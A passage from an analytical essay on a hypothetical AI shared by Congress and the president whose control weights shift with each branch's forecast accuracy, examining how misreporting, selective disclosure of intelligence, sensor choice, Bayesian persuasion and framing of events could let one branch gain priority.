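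Critch and Russell suggest, as future work, that principals might share information in exchange for a change in the weights. Under that arrangement, the executive would have to share the clerk's tips to gain any weight from them. With renewed forecasts, it gains weight without sharing them.

### Why Congress might not keep disagreeing

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's priors and still disagree. Critch and Russell expect principals to revise their beliefs somewhat when they learn that the other disagrees, and they assume that a "persistent disagreement" remains afterward. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a disagreement that comes from secret information. If Congress knows that the executive has read the intercepts, it can treat the executive's estimate of 80 percent as evidence.

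The mathematician Robert Aumann made this precise in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, but each learns something privately and updates by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

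For example, both branches might start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the foreign navy is preparing a blockade. The executive has an intercept that is four times as likely if a blockade is coming, so its probability rises to 80 percent. Congress has shipping insurance data that are twice as likely if no blockade is coming, so its probability falls to 33 percent. When the branches announce these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is without seeing it. If the intercept and the insurance data are independent, the odds are 1 × 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, and both branches move to 67 percent. More complicated cases take more than one exchange. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that people who keep announcing their revised figures will agree after a finite number of rounds, provided that the possible evidence is finite.

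Once the two branches agree on the probability of everything the AI might observe, the weights stop changing. So an honest executive whose only advantage was secret information would persuade Congress rather than gain priority over it.

Economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey reached a similar conclusion about trade in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose traders who share the same starting beliefs and dislike risk have already made every trade that benefits them all. Milgrom and Stokey proved that if some of them then receive private information, it can't lead to a new trade that all of them knowingly prefer, because the others can infer from one trader's eagerness that the trade is bad for them. Critch and Russell describe the moving weights as a way of settling bets, so the same reasoning applies to Congress. If the executive is keen to sign an agreement that rewards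 whoever predicts hostile reports, Congress should consider what intelligence the executive has already seen.

The president and Congress might want a shared AI because it acts quickly or reconciles their different aims. Neither benefit depends on a difference in beliefs, so the no-trade theorem does not rule out a shared AI. But secret information alone can't give both branches a reason to want moving weights.

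Real institutions depart from the assumptions of these theorems, most importantly because the branches may hold different beliefs before they see any evidence. An admiral and a committee chair who have read the same file can still disagree about whether the foreign government is bluffing, and Critch and Russell's theorem is best suited to such disagreements. Congress may also doubt that the executive sincerely holds its 80 percent estimate, since the White House wants support for its policy, or may think that analysts read too much into intercepts. The executive has no single congressional estimate to learn from unless Congress adopts one.

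Congress could also revise its estimate too far. In the comments on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, someone who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting cited experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and thought it was of higher quality. If Congress did the same, it would move past 67 percent toward the executive's 80 and undervalue its own insurance data. But if it ignored the executive's figure altogether, it would be betting against someone who had seen information it hadn't.

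### When a forecaster gains by misreporting

With renewed forecasts, each branch also has to decide every day whether to report what it believes. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who care only about their own weight. In each round, a forecaster privately estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, then reports a probability that may differ from that estimate. After the event, an algorithm multiplies the forecaster's weight by a number that depends on the report and the outcome. Honesty always maximizes the forecaster's expected weight only if that number is set by a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score to an honest report.

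Some natural rules fail this test. If the algorithm reduces a forecaster's weight in proportion to the gap between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who thinks an event is 49 percent likely does best to report zero. In one of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's examples, a second forecaster is certain that the event will happen. Together, their beliefs clearly favor the event, but the algorithm receives one report of zero and one of 100 percent, so it has to break a tie.

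The belief-weighted AI's rule is an extreme version of this one, because the probability a branch gave to the outcome equals one minus the gap. If the executive believes a hostile report is 80 percent likely, an honest forecast gives an expected multiplier of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while claiming to be certain of a hostile report gives 0.8.

The incentive is more complicated for the two branches because their weights must sum to one. A branch can gain by overstating its confidence when its weight is low and by reporting closer to the other branch's forecast when its weight is high. Suppose the executive believes an event is 80 percent likely, Congress reports 50 percent, and the executive wants the highest expected weight after the next report. If the executive's current weight is one-third or less, it should claim to be certain. If its weight is 0.5, it should report 83 percent. If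 its weight is 0.9, it should report about 69 percent, which is closer to Congress's figure.

Exaggeration is much less attractive over a long period. As in the frozen lake experiment, a single error wipes out a branch that claims certainty, so one that is right 80 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of surviving 20 reports. Honest forecasts make a branch's odds grow fastest in the long run, so the temptation to exaggerate is greatest just before a decision that matters more than all the later ones, such as whether to start a war.

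Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that an algorithm can make honesty optimal, even if the forecasters collude, by penalizing the square of the gap instead. But an AI that used this rule would no longer move the weights as Pareto optimality requires. Dividing each weight by the total would also bring back a small incentive to misreport.

Forecasters have other motives too. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who turn a 5 percent chance of rain into 25 percent because viewers dislike unexpected rain. Intelligence agencies face similar pressure. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that underpredicting a major event usually brings more blame than overpredicting it. If an agency overstated threats for this reason, the executive would lose priority. The White House might then want two sets of forecasts, one for warning people and one for the AI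 to score.

Rewarding the better forecaster can make the combined forecast worse, even when both forecasters are honest. Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two bettors whose beliefs never change in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. One thinks an event is 30 percent likely and the other thinks it is 80 percent likely, while the true probability is 60 percent. If both bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, the second bettor ends up with all the wealth and the market price settles at 80 percent. If both bet only a hundredth as much, both survive and the price averages 60 percent. An AI that used the priority weights to average the two branches' forecasts would have the same problem once one branch held all the weight.

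### How much secrets improve forecasts

Few studies show how much secret intelligence improves forecasts. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their own accuracy. Canada is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. Experts determined what happened in each case. The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.074. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

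The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious, especially on difficult or important questions. When they said 75 percent, for example, a figure closer to 90 percent would have been more accurate. Mandel and Barnes reduced the typical error in the stated probabilities from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points with a simple formula that pushed every forecast toward zero or 100 percent. A legislature that received such forecasts could apply the same formula and gain influence at the expense of the executive that supplied them.

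Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the Canadian questions were hard. Nearly all of them covered less than a year, and over half of the forecasts earned almost perfect scores. The best teams in a public forecasting tournament, which Tetlock and Mellers's own group had won, achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) studied 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely," which they converted into numbers. They again found that the analysts were accurate but too cautious, and they found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy. These results don't show how much secret information helped, because neither Canadian study gave the same questions to similar analysts without access to it.

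The United States ran something closer to that experiment. In 2010, intelligence officials opened a prediction market on their classified network, where employees traded points on world events and the prices served as forecasts. It attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The research agency that helped launch the market also paid for the public tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the classified market, according to *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. Both of them work for the company that grew out of the project.

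This result does not show that secrets are useless. The winning method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined forecast toward zero or 100 percent, while the classified market did neither. A review by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin found that a market of public forecasters did about as well as the market of intelligence employees, and that a simple average of the public forecasts did notably worse. The fairest comparison is probably between the two markets, where access to secrets made little difference. However, some of the employees may have been forecasting well outside their specialties.

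*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested whether reading intelligence reports improves forecasts. Experienced analysts made forecasts on 99 questions drawn from 41 reports, before and after reading the reports. Their second forecast was more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classified market's forecasts were off by 0.302 on average, while the probabilities that the readers thought the reports implied were off by 0.416. In a reply, *Too soon to tell* (2019), David Mandel pointed out that the readers' own updated forecasts were slightly more accurate than the market's.

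The questions in these studies were mostly about wars, elections and governments, and newspapers contain much of the relevant evidence. A shared AI would often observe things that are themselves secret, such as where a foreign vessel spent the night, and a good source could help forecasts about those things far more. None of these studies tested such forecasts.

The executive might also fail to use the best forecasts it has. Funding for the classified market ended in 2020, and one official Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. Of their 25 interviewees, 60 percent blamed bureaucratic politics, and 56 percent said that analysts or decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities. An AI that rewarded accuracy with control over military decisions would probably increase their interest.

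### AI forecasters and public information

Congress may now be able to get good forecasts without secret information or a large staff. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had probably caught up with *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, although the professionals had been well ahead in 2025. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places in the next Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups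 are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

It is less clear how much of this skill would carry over to the strait. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore score well by staying close to the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar objection and adds that AI models have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. That comparison used a small sample, and the company sells superforecasters' predictions.

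A public AI forecaster would help Congress most where its own forecasts are simply poor. If both branches used the same forecaster, they would make identical forecasts wherever neither had anything to add, and those observations would not change the weights. The weights would then change mainly on questions where one branch had information the forecaster lacked. For example, no prediction market covers tomorrow's naval report from the strait, so the executive would still have the clerk and Congress would still forecast 50 percent.

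## Withholding reports from the machine

A belief-weighted AI can score the two branches only on the reports it receives, and executive agencies choose those reports. *Selective disclosure* means passing on some true reports and withholding others.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect than lying. An auditor can expose a forged report by checking that one document, but has to know what else was in the file to expose an omission. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao 2022), a study of how people present large datasets to decision-makers, points out that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete.

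Agencies also keep reports secret for good reasons, usually because of how they obtained them. An agency that discloses selectively decides based on what a report says and whom it helps. One test is whether the agency would also have withheld a report that said the opposite. A rule that keeps everything from one informant out of the intelligence feed would pass, but a habit of keeping out reports of calm would not. Outsiders usually can't apply this test without seeing the reports.

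### Ten true reports

In the running example, the executive expects 80 percent of reports from the strait to be hostile and the legislature expects 50 percent. Each hostile report therefore multiplies the executive's odds by 1.6, and each quiet report multiplies them by 0.4. Suppose that each branch starts with a weight of 0.5 and that the agencies collect ten true reports, five hostile and five quiet. If the agencies deliver all ten, the executive's weight falls to about 0.10. If they deliver only the five hostile reports, its weight rises to about 0.91, well above the 0.75 at which the AI starts intercepting ships, even though every report the AI received was true.

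This calculation assumes that both priors treat the feed as complete. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) use "naive belief" for what someone would conclude if they thought they had seen all the evidence. The theorem does not require the branches to be naive. In Critch and Russell's model, each principal's prior includes its own account of how the state of the world produces the AI's observations, so the legislature can include in its prior the expectation that the agencies will filter the feed.

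Suppose reports arrive at irregular times and neither prior forecasts how many there will be. The results then depend on what each prior assumes about the feed:

| Reports delivered | Legislature's prior assumes | Executive's prior assumes | Executive's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | A complete feed | A complete feed | 0.10 |
| Five hostile | A complete feed | A complete feed | 0.91 |
| Five hostile | Only hostile reports arrive | A complete feed | 0.25 |
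| Five hostile | Only hostile reports arrive | Only hostile reports arrive | 0.50 |

A legislature that expects only hostile reports gives each one a probability of 1. The executive gives each one only 80 percent, so its forecast is worse, and after five reports its odds fall to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If both branches' priors account for the filter, the weights don't change, because both predicted the reports equally well.

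The executive therefore gains priority from a filter only to the extent that the legislature failed to foresee it. If the legislature's prior correctly describes what will arrive, filter included, its relative entropy is zero, so the logarithm of the executive's odds can't rise on average. But a filter that everyone foresees can still save the executive from a loss. In one case, the executive keeps a weight of 0.50 when the full set of reports would have left it with 0.10. The legislature could ask for a larger starting weight to compensate.

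Each branch knows the other's prior, so it is hard to plan a filter in secret. If the executive intended to withhold every quiet report and stated its beliefs honestly, it would give hostile reports a probability of 1, and Congress would see why. To benefit from the plan, the executive would have to keep claiming that the probability was 80 percent.

The executive might not plan to withhold reports when it signs. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people disagree about whether something is true, each expects more evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own starting view. Each branch likewise expects its own weight to rise as more reports arrive, so both could sincerely promise a complete feed. The temptation to filter comes later, when half the reports turn out to be quiet and perhaps a different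 president is in office.

### How much suspicion is enough

Congress probably won't know in advance whether the agencies will filter the feed, but its prior can allow for the possibility. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that the agencies withhold every quiet report and a 90 percent chance that they withhold nothing. An unbroken run of hostile reports raises the executive's weight to a peak of 0.72 at the fourth report, just short of an interception. The weight then falls as further hostile reports make the filter look more likely, and it drops below 0.5 at the eleventh. If Congress had initially put the chance of filtering at 31 percent, the first five hostile reports would have left the weights almost unchanged.

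This works only against a crude filter. The agencies could send one of the quiet reports along with the five hostile ones, which would prove that they were not withholding *every* quiet report. With the 10 percent suspicion, the executive's weight would be 0.82 instead of 0.72. Gao shows that people with a lot of data have good reason to drop observations until the rest look like what a more favorable world would have produced. Five hostile reports and one quiet one are close to the mix the executive predicted.

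Congress can also allow for the possibility that the agencies withhold only some reports. If it saw a 30 percent chance that they drop four out of five quiet reports and a 70 percent chance that they pass on everything, the same six reports would raise the executive's weight only to 0.68.

Too much suspicion is also dangerous. If the legislature predicts with probability 1 that every report will be hostile, the agencies can reduce its weight to zero by forwarding a single quiet report. Even a prediction of 95 percent leaves the legislature vulnerable. Five hostile reports would lower the executive's weight to 0.30, but one quiet report would then raise it to 0.63.

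The underlying problem is that the executive knows Congress's prior and also chooses which reports to send. As long as it has enough of both kinds, it can send whichever kind Congress has underestimated. Congress's only safe forecast is a copy of the executive's. The weights then never change, but Congress also gives up the bet that was its reason for accepting changeable weights.

### How a missing report can reveal its contents

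The AI could learn from missing reports as well as from the ones it receives. Two economists published the argument for this in 1981, using the example of sellers who know more than their customers.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this result *unraveling*.

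In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can detect concealment and always acts on a reasonable reading of what the salesman says, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

For the strait, the argument needs five premises:

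- The agencies can withhold reports but can't forge them.
- Sending a report costs the executive nothing.
- Both priors include the fact that ten reports exist.
- Both priors assume that the executive wants the AI to see hostile reports and not quiet ones.
- The priors draw the right conclusion when a report is missing.

If only five reports arrive, all of them hostile, the other five must be quiet, because the agencies would have sent any hostile ones. Each missing report had a probability of 20 percent under the executive's prior and 50 percent under the legislature's, the same as a quiet report. The AI therefore treats the missing reports as quiet, and the executive's weight falls to 0.10, as it would have if the agencies had sent everything.

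Intelligence agencies may not want what the White House wants. An agency that thinks the White House is being reckless might withhold reports of hostile activity. If Congress can't tell whether an agency supports the White House, it can't tell what missing reports mean.

Drawing the right conclusion from a missing report is also hard. Grossman's buyer can become suspicious during the sale, but a belief-weighted AI uses priors that the branches wrote at the start, so Congress has to put its suspicion in writing before any reports go missing. People may not be suspicious enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which one person chose which pieces of genuine evidence to show another, and the results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions. But in the laboratory experiment described in *Disclosure and Conditional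 Reasoning*, senders who could reveal two attributes instead of one disclosed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to be more skeptical about anything left out, and the receivers did not become more skeptical.

An AI can read all ten reports, which gives it one advantage over a human reader: the agencies can't say they left some out to save its time. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and the salesman shows that buyer the most favorable pieces. Members of Congress are in that position when they get a two-page summary.

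A rival source of information could reduce the need for suspicion. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the subject and what the parties want may not need competing informants. Competition doesn't generally help a decision-maker who lacks these advantages, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to advance their welfare. A shared AI is trying to advance the goals of both branches, and those goals are directly opposed on interceptions. But Congress would need its own reports to compete, and commercial satellite images and insurance data can't replace an informant inside the foreign navy.

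### When nobody can tell whether a report exists

The weakest premise for secret intelligence is that both priors include how many reports exist. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." He left open the case where the buyer can't check how much data the salesman has.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) study company managers who may or may not have news to report. A silent manager may be hiding bad news or may have no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Investors therefore don't assume the worst about a silent manager, which lets managers with bad news stay silent too, and only those with sufficiently good news disclose it.

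*Communication games between managers and market*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang 2025), gives a formula for how good news must be before a manager discloses it. To apply it to the strait, suppose every report has a grade from 0 (peaceful) to 100 (hostile), all grades are equally likely, and the executive wants Congress's estimate to be as high as possible. If the agencies have a 50 percent chance of having no report, they send any report graded above 41 and withhold the rest. Congress knows this, so when nothing arrives it estimates the grade at 41. If the chance is only 10 percent, the cutoff falls to 24. As the chance approaches zero, so does the cutoff, and the agencies disclose everything.

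Congress is right on average in this model because it knows how often the agencies have nothing to report. The results are worse if it misjudges that. Suppose that, under both priors, the agencies withhold every quiet report but may have no report at all on some nights. Over ten nights, the AI receives five hostile reports and nothing on the other five.

| Chance of no report on a given night, in both priors | Effect of one silent night on the executive's odds | Executive's weight after ten nights |
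|---|---|---|
| 0% | Multiplied by 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | Multiplied by 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 90% | Multiplied by 0.97 | 0.90 |

In the 50 percent case, the executive's prior gives a silent night a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the legislature's gives it 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The ratio is 0.8, so silence lowers the executive's weight much less than a quiet report would. The agencies actually had a report every night. Congress foresaw the filter but underestimated how often the agencies had a report, and that error was enough to raise the executive's weight past 0.75.

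Rappoport (2025) proves a general version of this in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*. Whatever evidence someone has, they are better able to persuade others who think they have less evidence. Rappoport cites a study in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. By the same logic, an executive that wanted priority would want Congress to underestimate its satellites and informants.

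Secret intelligence fits the exception closely. Because of the classification rules, Congress might not know that a source exists, let alone that one of its reports is missing. Informants also stop reporting for innocent reasons. If the agencies really have heard nothing this week from the clerk at the foreign navy's headquarters, they have no document that proves it.

Routine surveillance is different because Congress can notice a missing report. If it knows that a satellite passes over the strait every night, it can look up whether the sky was cloudy on a night with no image. Dai and colleagues show that when the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests the sender could have run, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by running that many, even uninformative ones, and showing every result. Without a known maximum, the sender cannot prove this, and even an honest sender may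 come under suspicion. The executive might therefore gain from telling Congress how many images its satellites can take.

Knowing which reports should exist does not guarantee that they arrive. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to submit their results to US regulators in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41 percent met the one-year deadline.

Later events sometimes expose withholding. In Jung and Kwon's example, investors learn bad news from elsewhere, and the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, which reveals that they had been holding something back. Similarly, a newspaper might report that the foreign fleet had stayed in port for a month, and the White House might answer with an old report that two ships had left. Congress would then know that the agencies had kept at least one report out of the feed. But with fixed priors,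 the discovery would affect the weights only if it reached the AI as an observation and the legislature's prior had allowed for it.

### Reports withheld to protect a source

Suppose all five hostile reports came from satellites and all five quiet ones came from a sailor on a foreign patrol boat. The agencies keep everything the sailor tells them out of the feed, because a leak could get the sailor killed. They would have withheld the sailor's reports even if they had been hostile, so their rule passes the test of treating opposite messages the same way. But the AI still receives only the five hostile reports. If both priors assume a complete feed, the executive's weight rises to 0.91, the same as if the agencies had hidden the quiet reports because they were quiet.

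Giving the reports even to a secure machine could expose the sailor, because engineers and auditors from both branches would probably have access to its records. The AI's behavior could also give the sailor away. If its vessels stopped following the patrol boat an hour after the sailor reported that the boat was harmless, the foreign navy might wonder how the Americans knew.

The agencies could instead tell the AI that five reports exist without revealing their contents. The AI's inference should then depend on why the agencies withheld them. If, under both priors, the agencies are protecting a source regardless of content, the missing reports have no effect and the executive's weight is 0.91. If, under both priors, they are hiding quiet reports, the weight is 0.10. The AI receives the same information in both cases, so the executive's share of control depends on an assumption about a motive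 that the AI can't observe.

Either assumption has drawbacks. If every withheld report counts as quiet under the priors, the executive loses priority when it protects an informant, and it may respond by taking more risks with informants' lives or recruiting fewer of them. If the priors allow for source protection as an explanation, any official who wants to hide a quiet report can claim to be protecting a source.

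Even sincere officials could skew the feed if they decide case by case. Jiang's slides also cover managers who lose something by disclosing. Suppose the executive considers the danger to the sailor as bad as a 10-point drop in Congress's estimate on the scale from 0 to 100. It would then send only reports graded above 20, even if Congress always knew when a report existed. The danger is the same for every report, but the executive would accept it only for the more hostile ones. A fixed rule for each source would prevent this, although it could still leave the AI with only the satellites' reports.

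Giving Congress its own source of information could help or hurt. Kartik and colleagues study several informed parties deciding what to disclose. If concealing evidence harms the party that conceals it, for example because auditors or whistleblowers may discover it, each party discloses more when the others do. If disclosing evidence harms the party that discloses it, each party discloses less when the others disclose more, and adding an informant can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the new informant has the opposite bias. Commercial satellite images might therefore lead the agencies to disclose more if they mainly fear getting caught, and less if they mainly fear for the sailor.

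## Choosing what is measured and how it is described

Even if the agencies passed on every report, executive officials would still decide which reports were produced. They choose where to point satellites, how sensitive to make a scanner's alarm and which events to count as attacks. The president can also help a forecast come true by sending warships to the place it concerns.

### Where the sensors point

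In the running example, the executive expects 80 percent of naval reports to be hostile and the legislature expects 50 percent. Suppose the executive is right about that, but the legislature is right about the ships unloading at the foreign port. The executive expects 60 percent of them to carry weapons and the legislature expects 30 percent. Finding weapons on a ship multiplies the executive's odds by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and finding none multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57.

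The AI has one satellite, which produces one report a day about either the navy or the port. Both branches start with a weight of 0.5.

| What the satellite watches | Average change in the executive's log odds per report | Executive's weight after 20 typical reports |
|---|---|---|
| The navy only | +0.193 | 0.98 |
| The navy 60% of the time, the port 40% | +0.042 | 0.70 |
| Both equally | +0.004 | 0.52 |
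| The port only | −0.184 | 0.02 |

Each branch is wrong about one question, so a satellite that divides its time equally between the two barely changes the weights. A 60–40 split in favor of the navy would, in 27 days, raise the executive's weight past 0.75, where the AI starts intercepting ships. An auditor would probably still find that split reasonable, since the navy may well seem the more important subject.

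To exploit this, the executive has to know which question it is right about. When the branches sign the agreement, it thinks it is right about both, but it can find out later by using sensors that don't feed the AI. After a few weeks of watching the port privately, it would realize that 60 percent was too high. It could then keep the AI's satellite over the naval base without faking or withholding any of the satellite's images.

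Congress might not object at first. It believes only half of the naval reports will be hostile, so it expects to gain about 0.22 in log odds from each one, compared with 0.18 from each report on the port. By its own estimate, it should prefer that the satellite watch the navy.

Congress could hedge by having its prior give a 50 percent chance to the executive's forecast on any question the executive chooses to watch, and a 50 percent chance to its own. Any series of reports on that question would then have at least half the probability under Congress's prior that it has under the executive's, so the executive's odds could at most double. Twenty typical naval reports would raise the executive's weight only to 0.66. The hedge also has a small downside, because if the executive is wrong, it at most halves the odds that Congress would otherwise have had. But Congress needs a separate hedge for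 every question. If the executive moved the satellite to a new subject on which it was right by the same margin, another 20 reports would raise its weight to 0.79.

The AI could instead aim the satellite itself, under the policy both branches accepted. That would take the choice away from the executive, at least while the AI controlled the satellite. But as the executive's weight rose, the AI would spend more time collecting information useful for the executive's goals.

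### A scanner that never misses

Officials also decide how a sensor works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that this kind of choice can change a decision even when the decision-maker is perfectly rational and knows how the sensor was designed.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both think the chance of guilt is 30 percent, and the judge convicts if it reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run but must report the results in full. The judge always acquits if there are no tests, and convicts 30 percent of the time if the tests are perfect. The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones, because the judge then convicts 60 percent of the time.

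The same arithmetic applies to a ship scanner. Suppose both branches agree that 30 of every 100 ships carry mines, and that the AI, with fixed equal weights, intercepts a ship when the chance of mines is at least 50 percent. The executive, which wants every ship stopped, installs a scanner that flags all 30 ships with mines and 30 of the 70 without them. A flagged ship then has a 50 percent chance of carrying mines, so the AI intercepts 60 of every 100 ships, half of them harmless.

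This works because the AI intercepts a ship only when the chance of mines reaches a threshold. A clear scan lowers that chance from 30 percent to zero, but the executive loses nothing because the AI would have let the ship pass anyway. A flag raises the chance to 50 percent, which is just enough for the AI to intercept. The average across all ships is still 30 percent, as Bayes' rule requires, but the AI goes from intercepting none of them to intercepting most. Its decisions are no more accurate than before. Letting every ship pass would be right for 70 ships in 100, and following the scanner is also right for 70, made up of the 40 it clears and half of the 60 it flags.

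Anticipating the trick does not help, because the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model already knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Congress would need a say in how the scanner works, but the executive could reasonably argue at a hearing against changing a scanner that never misses a mine.

### Changing beliefs and changing weights

So far the scanner has changed only what the AI believes about particular ships. Both branches know how it works and agree about the ships, so both give a flag a probability of 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the weights stay the same. By contrast, a branch can gain weight by forecasting the weather without changing what the AI believes about any particular ship.

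When the branches disagree about the ships, the choice of scanner can affect the executive's odds. Suppose the executive thinks 60 percent of ships at the port carry weapons, the legislature thinks 30 percent do, and the legislature is right. A scanner replaces the satellite and flags every ship with weapons and three out of seven without them. The executive expects it to flag 77 percent of ships and the legislature expects 60 percent, so a flag multiplies the executive's odds by 1.29, compared with 2 under the satellite. A clear scan multiplies them by 0.57, as it did before. On average, the executive now loses 0.073 in log odds per ship instead of 0.184.

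A less precise sensor therefore helps the branch that is wrong keep more of its weight. The executive would want sharp images of the navy and blurry ones of the port. If the AI watched both equally but used this scanner at the port, the executive's weight after 20 typical reports would be 0.77 instead of 0.52. Congress would lose much of the evidence that would have proved it right, even though it had not misunderstood anything, since both priors account for the false alarms.

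### Persuading someone who disagrees

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same beliefs. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to people who openly disagree, which is the situation moving weights are meant for.

In one of their examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency could be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the two of them give these values different probabilities:

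| Benefit | Politician | Bureaucrat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects, which is initially 1.7. The politician thinks this is far too optimistic, and expects that a test revealing the exact benefit would reduce effort to 1.1 on average. However, the politician can raise expected effort with a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. Otherwise, the bureaucrat still thinks 2 is much more likely than 1, and effort rises to 1.83. The politician is 90 percent sure that the benefit isn't 1.5, and so expects effort to average 1.8.

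If the two people had agreed on the probabilities, no test could have raised average effort. Alonso and Câmara proved that when two people disagree, for almost every pair of starting beliefs, some test benefits its designer. The result requires at least three possible states of the world, a decision-maker whose action depends only on the average they expect, and a designer whose payoff varies smoothly with that action. Disagreement gives the designer a reason to use a test but no new ways to persuade, because the possible tests and the beliefs they lead to correspond one to one with those under agreement.

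There are exceptions. If there are only two possible states and the two sides want sufficiently opposed responses to them, no test helps the designer, whatever their beliefs. The president and Congress may sometimes be in that position.

The gain also appears only when it is calculated from the designer's own beliefs. The bureaucrat puts the chance of the first result at 40 percent and expects effort to average 1.7, the same as before. A careful bureaucrat would therefore see no reason to refuse the test, and Congress might not refuse one either.

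In a belief-weighted AI, such a test would also change the weights. Suppose the AI served the politician and the bureaucrat equally. Finding that the benefit was not 1.5 would make the bureaucrat work harder, but the politician had given that result a probability of 0.9 and the bureaucrat only 0.6. The finding would therefore multiply the politician's odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and raise the politician's weight to 0.6. Alonso and Câmara found that, with the best tests in this kind of example, the designer is always more confident than the other person of getting the favorable results. An executive that chose tests to persuade Congress would therefore also be choosing tests that it expected to increase its own weight.

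### Who decides what happened

If a branch's prior gives a probability to "hostilities" or an "imminent threat," someone has to decide from satellite images and scans whether it occurred. *Framing* means making that decision, which also settles whose forecast was right.

Suppose the AI is about to support a limited air campaign. The executive puts the chance of hostilities at 20 percent, and Congress puts it at 60 percent. During the campaign, US drones destroy dozens of targets and nobody shoots down an American aircraft. If the AI records this as hostilities, the executive's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If it records no hostilities, the executive's weight rises to 0.67. The executive's odds are six times as high with the second label as with the first, even if the two branches agree about everything that happened.

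The executive would sometimes want a broad definition, such as when it had forecast an "imminent threat", a phrase at the center of the dispute over the 2026 war with Iran. A president could define threats broadly and hostilities narrowly without contradicting any statute, and gain weight from both definitions.

### The Libya argument

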